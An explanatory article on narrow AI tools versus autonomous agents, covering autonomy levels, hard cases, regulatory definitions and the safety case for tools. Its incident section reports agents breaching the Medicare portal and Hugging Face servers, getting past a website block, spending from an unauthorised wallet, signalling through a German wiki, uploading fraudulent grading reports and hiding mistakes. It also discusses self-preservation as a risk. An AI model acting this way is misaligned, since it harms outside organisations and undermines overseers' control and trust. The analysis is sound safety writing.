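# Narrow AI tools and autonomous general agents: how they differ, whether tools are safer, and what standards would require

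## What do "narrow AI tool" and "autonomous general agent" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do and how much they do without human direction. A narrow AI tool is built for a limited set of tasks, and a person uses or acts on its output. An autonomous general agent ("general agent" for short) plans and acts over many steps, in many domains, with little human direction. People have argued since at least 2012 about which is safer to build, and some campaigners now want governments to encourage tools and restrict general agents.

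Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a clear case of a narrow tool. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which laboratories need months or years to work out by experiment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, plus the sequences of related proteins, and computes where the atoms sit. It also scores how reliable the prediction is for each amino acid. In a blind test in 2020, on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet made public, the median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström across.

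A biologist doesn't even need to run the network, because its predictions are in a public database. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database had drawn more than 4.5 million users by the time of the update it describes. The biologist looks up a protein and sees a model of its structure, coloured by confidence. The biologist then decides what to do, and might plan an experiment around the high-confidence regions, distrust the rest, or drop the idea.

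The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A user gives it access to a computer and a goal, such as finding the cause of a fault in a large body of software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in testing the system ran loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Each subagent is an AI process working on part of the job. Anthropic offers the same system for quantitative finance, physics calculations, hardware design and animation.

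A rival from OpenAI works through the screen. Fortune (2026) described its "computer use" feature as an attempt to navigate a computer as a human would, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software. If Astra asks a question and the user does not reply, it proceeds on assumptions where it can and waits only on consequential decisions. The model itself judges which decisions are consequential. OpenAI has since released a successor, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* again lists better computer use among the improvements.

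These systems differ from AlphaFold in range and in how directly their output takes effect, rather than in skill, since AlphaFold outdoes any person at its one job. AlphaFold's output is a predicted protein structure with error estimates, and it changes nothing until a biologist acts on it. An agent's output is a click, a sent email or a command that the computer carries out, and the user may look at the result only after hundreds of such steps.

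### Model, system and scaffold

The word "AI" can mean a trained network or the whole product built around it, and the answer to the safety question often depends on which is meant. The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the network scores well at its task. The system is the model plus the software, permissions and people around it. According to Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, developers had by then added to bare models tools for searching the web, editing documents and running programs, as well as "scaffolding" that connects the inputs and outputs of one or more networks. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI.

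A scaffold, which engineers also call a "harness", is software that can turn a model that only produces text into an agent. The software sends the model a goal and a list of permitted commands. If the model's reply contains a command, the software runs it, adds the result to the record of what has happened so far, and sends the whole record back. This repeats until the model outputs a signal that the job is done or the software reaches a limit. A scaffold doesn't have to give a model any means of acting, though. In Aguirre's example, one copy of a model proposes several solutions to a mathematics problem, another checks them and a third writes up the result.

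The setup around a model can greatly affect its performance, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. In this test, a system has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% under the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% under OpenAI's own. OpenAI attributes the difference to two changed settings, which it says did not target the test. The model was the same in both runs, so the 37-point gap has to come from the setup around it, though this is only one benchmark.

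Stronger models also need less scaffolding. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even when a harness gave them extra tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone, with no maps or navigation aids. So turning a capable question-answering model into an agent now takes less engineering than it used to. Aguirre expected something similar in March 2025, giving 90% odds that AI would reach human-level agency by combining existing models with known techniques, 5% that it would get there through scale alone, and 5% through new inventions.

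### Autonomy, generality and capability

Three properties do most of the work in telling these systems apart, and they belong to systems more than to models.

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving its steps. Aguirre describes a spectrum with passive systems at one end, which provide information and leave the action to the user. Agents take actions themselves, and the less outside input or oversight they get, the more autonomous they are.

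Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, including tasks it was not trained for. A narrow system needs retraining before it can take on a new task. For Aguirre, the practical difference is in what people can predict. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but people know it will only play chess. With a general system, people can't predict the range of tasks either. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, learned to predict text and picked up abilities its trainers had neither planned nor foreseen. Some people call language models narrow because predicting words is a single task. Aguirre thinks this is misleading because predicting text well takes so many different skills. That seems right, since generality depends on the range of things a system can do, however simple its training objective was.

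Capability, which Aguirre calls "intelligence", is how well a system does its tasks compared with human experts. He warns that there is no single human level to compare with, since people differ enormously and an AI system can be far better than them at one task and much worse at another.

Capability also limits how much autonomy is worth having. If a job takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is p to the power n. In Aguirre's example, a system that is 97% reliable per step completes a 20-step job about half the time (0.97 to the power 20 is 0.54). On a 200-step job, the same system would succeed roughly once in 440 attempts, and it would need about 99.65% reliability per step to succeed half the time. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them, so it underestimates the chance of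 success for an agent that tests its work as it goes. Still, it helps explain why general systems stayed tool-like for as long as they did. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that this was partly by design but largely because the systems were not competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions.

If autonomy, generality and capability can each be high or low, there are eight combinations. In the table below, high autonomy means taking many steps in a row without a person's approval, high generality means working in many unrelated domains, and high capability means performing at or near the level of skilled humans on much of what the system does. The bidding bot and the small question-answering language model are Aguirre's own examples, from *Engineering the future* in the web edition of his essay *Keep The Future Human*.

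| Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | A basic spell-checker that underlines doubtful words |
| Low | Low | High | AlphaFold |
| Low | High | Low | A small language model that answers questions |
| Low | High | High | GPT-6 Astra answering questions in a chat window, with no tools |
| High | Low | Low | An auction bidding bot |
| High | Low | High | A self-driving car |
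| High | High | Low | A small language model running in an agent scaffold |
| High | High | High | Claude Fable 5.2 directing subagents for days |

Narrow tools fill the top two rows of the table and general agents the bottom two, but neither term indicates how capable a system is. The four rows between them matter just as much because they hold general systems that only answer and narrow systems that act. An argument for narrowness therefore does not necessarily favour chatbots, which can be general, and an argument against autonomy also applies to self-driving cars, which are narrow. GPT-6 Astra's row in the table stops applying as soon as someone connects it to a computer, even though the model itself does not change.

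Two of the table's entries are debatable. The table lists AlphaFold where Keep The Future Human lists AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a capable but narrow and very controllable system. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre counts Go programs among "narrow superhuman agents", presumably because they choose their own moves throughout a game. AlphaFold is a clearer example because it doesn't raise that doubt.

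What belongs in the bottom row depends on how capable a system must be to qualify. Aguirre reserves the term "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and in March 2025 he listed no existing example. Measured against that standard, the systems of late 2026 perform unevenly across tasks. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which draws on real freelance projects. That is more than double its predecessor's 17.9%, but the model is still far from able to do every freelancer's work.

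### Augmentation and automation

People often confuse the difference between tools and agents with the difference between augmentation and automation. Augmentation means using AI to help someone do a task better while that person still does it or makes the decisions. Automation means using AI to do the task in the person's place. A self-driving car is about as narrow as a useful system can be, but it replaces the driver. A general chatbot can work on a lawyer's drafts all day while the lawyer decides every point. Asking for AI that supports workers instead of replacing them is therefore different from asking for narrow AI, though people often ask for both.

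Whether a system automates or augments human work can also depend on how broadly the "task" is defined. AlphaFold automates the prediction of a protein's structure, which augments the work of a biologist trying to understand a disease.

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider based an early case for working with computers on that relation between the step and the job. In 1957 he logged his own working hours, and *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and then saw the answer as soon as they were done. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines do the routine work in between. People would also handle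 the very improbable situations, which together are too common to neglect.

Licklider distinguished this "symbiosis" from automation, but noted that some systems of his day fell between the two. Engineers had tried to automate these systems fully and fallen short, so the remaining human operators mainly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate. They were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. Licklider also expected symbiosis to be temporary. Citing an Air Force study's estimate that machines would not be capable of military thinking before about 1980, he allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

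Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated the person as part of the system. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines augmentation as raising a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. The system he wanted to improve was a trained human being together with that person's artifacts, language and methods. In his example, an architect works at a screen three feet wide. A computer "clerk" draws the hillside, keeps the lists and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. On this account, a computer alone doesn't augment anyone, because the gain depends just as much on training and working habits.

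### Karnofsky's tool and agent

Licklider and Engelbart wanted computers to be useful. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known early statement of the idea that a tool might also be *safer* than an agent. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on making a future superhuman AI "friendly", for assuming that any such AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his full text.

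Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores each one on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He then described a tool and an agent as two small programs. Both first calculate the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, showing what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well, while the agent executes A.

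Karnofsky thought, without great confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If programmers can separate the scoring from the execution in code, they can leave out the execution and display the results instead. Practically all software he knew of could already run this way. He argued that an AGI in tool mode would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one in agent mode, and that researchers could even use it to help work out how to build a safe agent. He answered the worry that a tool might need to go out and gather data by saying that its data set, D, stays fixed, and that the tool can recommend collecting more data and explain why.

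Karnofsky makes two claims here. The first is that a person decides whether to act on what the program calculates. The second is that the program as a whole has no goal of its own, and so no reason to trick the user. The first can be true without the second. For example, developers might train a navigation app to maximise the share of drivers who follow its suggestions. The app would still only display routes, but its training would favour whatever display persuades drivers, accurate or not. The lack of an "execute" step therefore doesn't guarantee the second claim, which depends on how developers build and train the system.

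His tool was also a fully general intelligence that only reports, not a narrow system, so he was proposing to remove only autonomy. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. According to LessWrong's summary, he argued that tool AI posed similar specification and safety problems.

### Where all three properties are high

Aguirre keeps Karnofsky's word "tool" but defines "Tool AI" differently, as any AI that remains a controllable instrument for human use. This includes narrow systems, general systems of roughly human ability, and combinations of the two under human oversight. It can also include "competent but narrow and controllable agents", which Karnofsky's definition would rule out. Aguirre wants to exclude systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. Keep The Future Human ranks danger by how many of these properties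 a system has. It describes systems with one as the least problematic, and those with two as more useful but riskier, requiring major efforts to manage. It argues that nobody should build full AGI or superintelligence, which would have all three.

Combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence is much more dangerous than having only some of them, because each missing property leaves people some control over the system. A superhuman Go program that is not general can do nothing except play Go. If a highly intelligent general system only answers questions, someone has to decide whether to act on the answers. When a weak agent works across many domains, people can usually see its mistakes and step in. A system with all three properties can act in situations nobody planned for, without waiting for approval, and more capably than the people who might want to stop it. Aguirre adds that this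 combination is currently unique to humans and is what would let companies replace people wholesale.

Aguirre argues from definitions and from a comparison with humans, and does not offer incident records or experiments to show that danger rises with the number of properties. Counting the three properties also treats them as equally important. A narrow but extremely capable system in a hazardous field might well be more dangerous than a mediocre all-rounder. The account is a plausible guide to what people might lose control of, and it is specific enough that Aguirre has based proposals for legal liability and tiers of regulation on it.

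It also describes what at least one leading company is trying to build. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's long-standing definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes autonomy explicitly, while "outperform humans" refers to capability and "most economically valuable work" to generality. OpenAI said at the launch that Astra probably marks the beginning of AGI in this sense. Aguirre and OpenAI agree quite closely on what AGI is but disagree about whether to try to build it.

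A system outside the intersection can still do harm. Aguirre says a tool is neither inherently safe nor inherently unsafe, and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Keep The Future Human says the remaining risks would include a capable, obedient system used by someone who wants to make chemical weapons, which today takes money and a team of willing chemists. Such a system would not need much autonomy, since the person using it would supply the goal and carry out the steps.

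## How can one tell a tool from an agent in hard cases?

AlphaFold is clearly a tool, and Claude Fable 5.2 running for days is clearly an agent, but many products are harder to place. No agreed definition settles these cases. In a survey of research on agents, *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that even leading AI companies emphasise different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a large language model that directs its own process and use of software tools. A trading program that follows fixed rules is therefore an agent by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's, because it contains no language model.

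Some people reject the word "agent" for AI. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, argues in *AI is not an agent* (2025) that an agent must act with forethought, intention and self-reflection, that machines currently can't, and that all AI is therefore a tool. On this usage Claude Fable 5.2 is also a tool, and people would need another word for the difference that the safety debate is about, between software that drafts an email and software that sends it.

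### One model, three uses

Suppose a company has trained one language model to write code. In a code editor, a programmer types half a line, the editor sends the surrounding code to the model, and a suggested ending appears. The programmer accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. In a chat window, the programmer pastes in an error message and asks what went wrong. The model outputs an explanation and a corrected function, but the project doesn't change unless the programmer copies the function in. In an agent scaffold, the programmer describes a new feature in the morning and leaves. The system edits files, runs the tests and fixes what fails, and by evening the programmer has a finished change to review.

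The three uses differ only in the system around the model, so "tool" and "agent" are labels for systems, not models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes safety as at least as much a property of the system as of the model, but adds that the model still matters a great deal. It matters here too, because a weak model in the same scaffold would probably get stuck long before evening.

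Even the system may be too coarse a unit to classify, because two people can run the same product with different degrees of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a feature of each deployment, which depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises it. At the time of the study, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

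### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build in-house, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. The coding examples below are illustrations.

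| Level | User's role | What the user does | Coding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and approves anything the system proposes to do | Accepting a suggested line, or asking about an error |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The user writes the main logic while the system writes the tests |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the system leads | The system proposes a design, asks which database to use, and revises |
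| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves failures and signs off consequential actions | A day's work alone, with sign-off before release |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can shut everything off, but has no other control | A day's work alone, including release to customers |

The levels measure autonomy but not generality, so suggesting a line of code and answering a question are both level 1, even though a general chatbot can answer questions about far more than code. Doing a day's work alone is level 4 or 5, depending on whether the developer requires a person to approve something along the way.

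Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and that its skill does not determine it. To show this, they describe a single agent at all five levels, with the same model, software tools and request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the user does the research while the agent suggests search queries and summarises pages. At level 5 the agent turns the request into a finished report with data analysis and figures. They also separate autonomy from what an agent has the means to do. A program that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator is highly autonomous but can affect very little.

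Real products often span several levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found that a single chat product could run at level 1 in ordinary conversation and between levels 3 and 5 in its "deep research" mode. In business software, people set up HubSpot's Breeze agents at levels 1 to 3, but a deployed agent can run at level 5 whenever a database change triggers it. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of such mixed products may not anticipate which requests will lead to real actions. If a rule must assign a product one level, the highest a user can reach seems safest. Feng and colleagues take this approach in proposing "autonomy certificates", which would state a maximum level and need renewal if the developer gave the agent new tools or a new environment.

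Some ways of working don't fit any level well. A programmer who has turned on automatic approval in Claude Code is no longer an approver, but isn't quite an observer either, since an observer can only switch the agent off. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code to redirect or correct it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But Anthropic reports elsewhere that users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see. Someone who accepts nearly every prompt is formally an approver but may not be checking much.

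### Five hard cases

**A chess engine** can be a tool or an agent, depending on how it is used. When a player uses it to analyse a finished game, it lists good moves with scores, which is what Karnofsky meant by a tool. When a website runs it against human opponents, it chooses and plays every move. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated AlphaGo, a comparable program for Go, on four scales from 0 to 5. It scored 3 for autonomy, 2 for the complexity of its goals, 1 for generality and 1 for "efficacy", their term for how much a system can affect its surroundings. AlphaGo is an agent by most definitions, but it can affect its surroundings so little that the label has little bearing on safety.

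**A driverless car** is narrow, but nobody approves its steering. Carmakers use a scale from 0 to 5, in which a level 2 car needs an attentive driver and a level 4 car needs none under specified conditions. "Narrow agent" describes a level 4 car better than "narrow tool" or "general agent" does. Its mistakes, unlike AlphaGo's, happen in the physical world, and people often can't undo them.

A trading bot may differ from a financial adviser program by a single connection that lets it place trades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, and the forecasting inside the two could be identical. The company that supplies the model may be unable to tell which kind of system it is used in, so the firm running the system has to classify it. When Anthropic examined almost a million actions by its customers'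 agents, one group, cryptocurrency trading, scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not determine whether the trades were real or simulated.

**A recommendation feed** is probably the hardest of the five. A video app ranks thousands of clips and shows the top few. The viewer decides whether to watch, so the feed looks passive on Aguirre's spectrum, but no person approves the rankings, and the company may train the software to keep people watching. The feed operates in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a "mediated" environment, where a system affects the world only through what people decide and do. They give a system with sweeping influence in a mediated environment the same efficacy score, 4 out of 5, as one with intermediate influence in a physical environment. A feed resembles a tool to the viewer, but for the company it works as a narrow agent that acts by choosing what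 to display. As with the navigation app that developers train to be persuasive, the lack of an "execute" step is only weak evidence that the feed is a tool.

**A general model that only answers questions** is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, though not a narrow one. Its classification as a tool or an agent can depend on whether the definition covers only what the system does now or also what someone could soon turn it into.

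### Two wordings of "strong autonomy"

Two closely related proposals answer that question differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025) counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "is able to perform" many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. A month later, Aguirre used nearly the same wording but also included systems that "can easily be made to perform" them. Both give driverless cars and trading bots as examples of such systems and GPT-4 as one that does not qualify.

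| System | Institute: "is able to perform" | Aguirre: or "can easily be made to perform" |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No |
| Driverless car | Yes | Yes |
| Trading bot | Yes | Yes |
| Program that only recommends trades | No | Yes, if connecting it to a trading account is easy |
| GPT-4 answering questions | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra answering questions, with no tools | No | Yes |

GPT-6 Astra changes class because OpenAI already sells the same model as an agent that operates a computer, so the conversion is clearly feasible. The change has large consequences because both proposals set stricter requirements for systems that have more of the three properties to a high degree. The Institute put OpenAI's o3 model in the tier for systems with two of the three, since it was general and highly capable. Under Aguirre's wording, a comparable model that a short program could turn into an agent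 would have all three and fall into the AGI tier, even if its developer sold it only as a chatbot.

Aguirre presumably left GPT-4 out because it was too unreliable over many steps for a scaffold to make it strongly autonomous. If so, the autonomy score depends partly on capability, and the three properties are less independent than counting them suggests. His wording also moves the label partly back from the system to the model. Stronger models need less scaffolding, so "easily" will cover more and more systems, but neither proposal specifies how much work counts as easy.

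The Institute's wording suits a finished product that its developer hosts and controls, because it describes what users can do with that product. Aguirre's wording is more realistic for a model that has open weights or that customers can call from their own software. The developer doesn't decide what people build around such a model, so a promise that it only answers questions gives little assurance.

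### Defining tools by design or by control

A tool can be defined by how people built it or by whether they can control it. Aguirre's proposed liability rules use the first approach. Under these rules, a system is narrow if it has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that its makers specifically designed and trained it for, and passive if it has very little ability, "even under modest modification", to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement. An inspector could check much of this from the system's training, permissions and test results.

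A system's design can still be misleading, especially if the system writes software. Staufer and colleagues left GitHub Copilot out of their index because it only does coding. They included Claude Code, which Anthropic also advertised for coding, because it can do general-purpose tasks by writing and running programs. A coding agent with broad access to a computer can therefore do more than the coding it is marketed for.

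The Future of Life Institute defines "Tool AI" as AI that people can control to a level of assurance that matches the system's risk. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Institute, similarly defines it in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against racing China to AGI, as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He counts autonomous driving as Tool AI, and today's military AI too, on the grounds that commanders don't want to lose control of their technology. AGI fails his definition only because nobody yet knows how to control it. If a company found out how, it could sell AGI as a drug company sells an approved medicine.

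With a definition like this, "Tool AI is controllable" is true by definition and gives no information about any actual system. The definition could also count a general agent as Tool AI, because the Institute would allow a strongly autonomous, general and intelligent system if its developer proved mathematically that it met set requirements, including never resisting being turned off. Read strictly, the definition would also exclude AlphaFold until auditors had examined it, since the Institute wants safety audits even for systems with only one of the three properties.

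There is a good case for defining tools this way in a law. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug and aircraft rules do, and it stops a dangerous system from passing simply because it is narrow. But switching between the two kinds of definition weakens an argument. The Institute says that Tool AI built "to solve specific problems" can deliver almost all the benefits of AI without AGI, and it cites AlphaFold. That is evidence about narrow systems, but it doesn't establish that every narrow system is controllable or that people could control a general agent.

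### Measuring how tool-like a system is

Some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone can yet measure how "tool-like" a system is. They compare this to telling living from non-living matter, where people recognise the clear cases but can't say exactly what separates them. In their view, nobody can explain precisely why some systems seem to pursue outcomes while others just turn inputs into outputs. If they are right, there is no agreed way to test a prediction that future AI will do long, difficult projects and remain as tool-like as GPT-4.

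A panel could rate systems without a formal boundary between tools and agents, judging the clear cases and leaving the borderline ones undecided. A better approach is to break "tool-like" into the properties it covers, since researchers can already measure some of them, at least roughly.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". A tester chooses a set of tasks and a required success rate, then runs the agent without help. If the agent reaches the required rate, it is a level 5 agent. If it falls short, the tester begins to approve or reject its actions, then to give feedback, and so on, until the agent reaches the rate. The least involvement it needs to do so determines its level. The result depends on the tasks and the required rate, so an agent might be at level 5 when 60% is enough and at level 3 when the tester requires 95%. The result also depends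 on the agent's skill, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability.

Anthropic measured autonomy in use by timing how long Claude Code worked before it stopped. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this steady rise as a sign that autonomy in use depends on users' trust and the product's design as well as the model's ability. Anthropic acknowledges that time is an imperfect measure, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so looks less autonomous.

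Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates what a model can do from how fully it uses those abilities. The researchers estimate a model's abilities by testing it on subtasks, then give it a larger task that combines those subtasks. For example, a model that could take many measurements to get an accurate estimate but stops after a few counts as less goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method that also changes the agent's environment, gives the agent tasks with several goals, and examines the model's internal representations.

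These methods counter the claim that nothing about the distinction can be measured, but they compare behaviour with a goal that the experimenters already have in mind. Karnofsky's safety argument depends on evidence that a system has no goal of its own, including any that nobody thought to test for. The sceptics have a much stronger case on that point. An inspector can check what a system has permission to do and roughly how much help it needs, but can't yet certify that it has no hidden goals.

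## Why might narrow tools be safer to deploy widely?

The case for narrow tools depends on four claims:

- People lose control of an AI system only if it is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable.
- A person who decides what to do with a system's output can stop its errors before they cause harm.
- Developers can test a system properly if its task is limited.
- People can get most of the benefits of AI without general agents.

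Karnofsky, Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute each argue for some of these claims, but evidence for one does little to support the others. The claims also favour different systems. A general chatbot leaves every action to its user, which counts towards its safety, but nobody can test it on everything people might ask. A driverless car has a limited task, but it acts on its decisions without a person checking them first. AlphaFold has a limited task and also leaves every action to its user, so it makes the argument look easier than it is.

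### Losing control

The Future of Life Institute fears that a system combining generality, capability and autonomy could deceive people, make long-term plans and pursue goals that "by default include self-preservation and resource acquisition". The usual reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and has more money, computers or access. A system would need some generality to recognize that being switched off would interfere with its task, some capability to prevent it, and enough autonomy to have the chance.

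The claim is too strong if "losing control" includes any system that people can't recall. A computer worm is narrow and not intelligent in any useful sense, yet it spreads between machines without anyone's approval, and its author usually can't recall it. But a worm can't find a new way in once engineers fix the flaw it exploits. The claim is more plausible if it means a lasting loss of control, in which people try to stop the system and fail.

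The three properties may also be hard to separate. In a footnote to Keep The Future Human, Aguirre says that greatly increasing any one of them tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

Loss of control is only one risk. Aguirre concedes that tools are not inherently safe, though he does not consider them inherently unsafe either. The chainsaw, his own example, injures people, but in ways its maker can foresee and partly guard against. He expects AI tools to bring more effective scams and fake images of real people, large job losses over a period of years, and feeds tailored to each person's weaknesses. Some narrow tools, such as models that design proteins, also pose specific dangers. Aguirre's answer to whether people can manage all this is "a clear...maybe", provided that tools stay about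 as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025. Today's leading systems are far more capable.

### A person between output and action

If AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure incorrectly, the error does no harm until a biologist relies on it, and then it probably wastes an experiment. An autonomous agent's error can take effect before anyone checks it. AI companies disclosed many such errors in 2026.

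OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a series of public incident reports in September, starting with six cases. "Misalignment" here means that a model fails to follow instructions, or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The total had reached 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

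In one case from June, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its request. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but it carried on. During a test, another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". A third accessed and changed internal systems while researching data for a dashboard. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

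The breach of a portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is one of the better documented incidents because the government released its emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used to build a timeline. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health body, it broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day, 12 weeks after the breach.

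In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had hacked real systems during testing. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board.

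A system that could only answer questions could not have done most of this. The exceptions are mainly in OpenAI's first six reports. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes these as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

| Incident | What the system had to be able to do | Could a system that only answers have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Download of hospital bed data | Send requests to a website | No |
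| Breach of the Medicare portal | Connect to a government server | No |
| Cryptocurrency payment | Make payments | No |
| Changes to internal systems | Operate other software | No |
| Breach of Hugging Face | Run code on outside servers | No |
| Messages on the German wiki | Write to a website | No |
| Fraudulent grading reports | Write a report and upload it | In part: it could write the false report but not upload it |
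| Hidden mistakes and invented data | Produce text | Yes |

A system that only answers questions could still have suggested any of these actions. But a researcher would then have had to get round a government website's access controls personally, and most would presumably have refused. Human judgement protects well against actions that look wrong, but less well against invented data, which looks like any other data. This is especially true if the reader asked the system because they didn't know the answer. Trials of human oversight measure how often people catch such errors.

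The Medicare case also supports making tools narrow, apart from the question of whether they can act. The agent's job was research, and the harm came from a skill that the job did not require. A program that could only look up published spending tables could not have reached the rest of the server. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that the software an agent can use contributes significantly to what goes wrong. In one of its examples, an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left it unusable.

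These incidents don't provide a failure rate, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Several come from tests of internal models, so they may not reflect how the public products behave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue covering several companies, warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. A list of misaligned agents would also leave out a narrow program that misreads medical scans. So the incidents are good evidence that the ability to act makes some harms possible, but they can't show that tools cause less harm overall.

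They were also not a lasting loss of control. OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, as Forlini reports. People could still restrict these systems once they knew what had happened, but they often took months to find out.

### Testing a limited task

Suppose a developer runs a program on n independent cases and it gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the developer finds the value of p that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were any higher, the program would get every case right less than 5% of the time.

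If a program completes 3,000 trials without failing, the "rule of three" supports the claim that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. One failure in those trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

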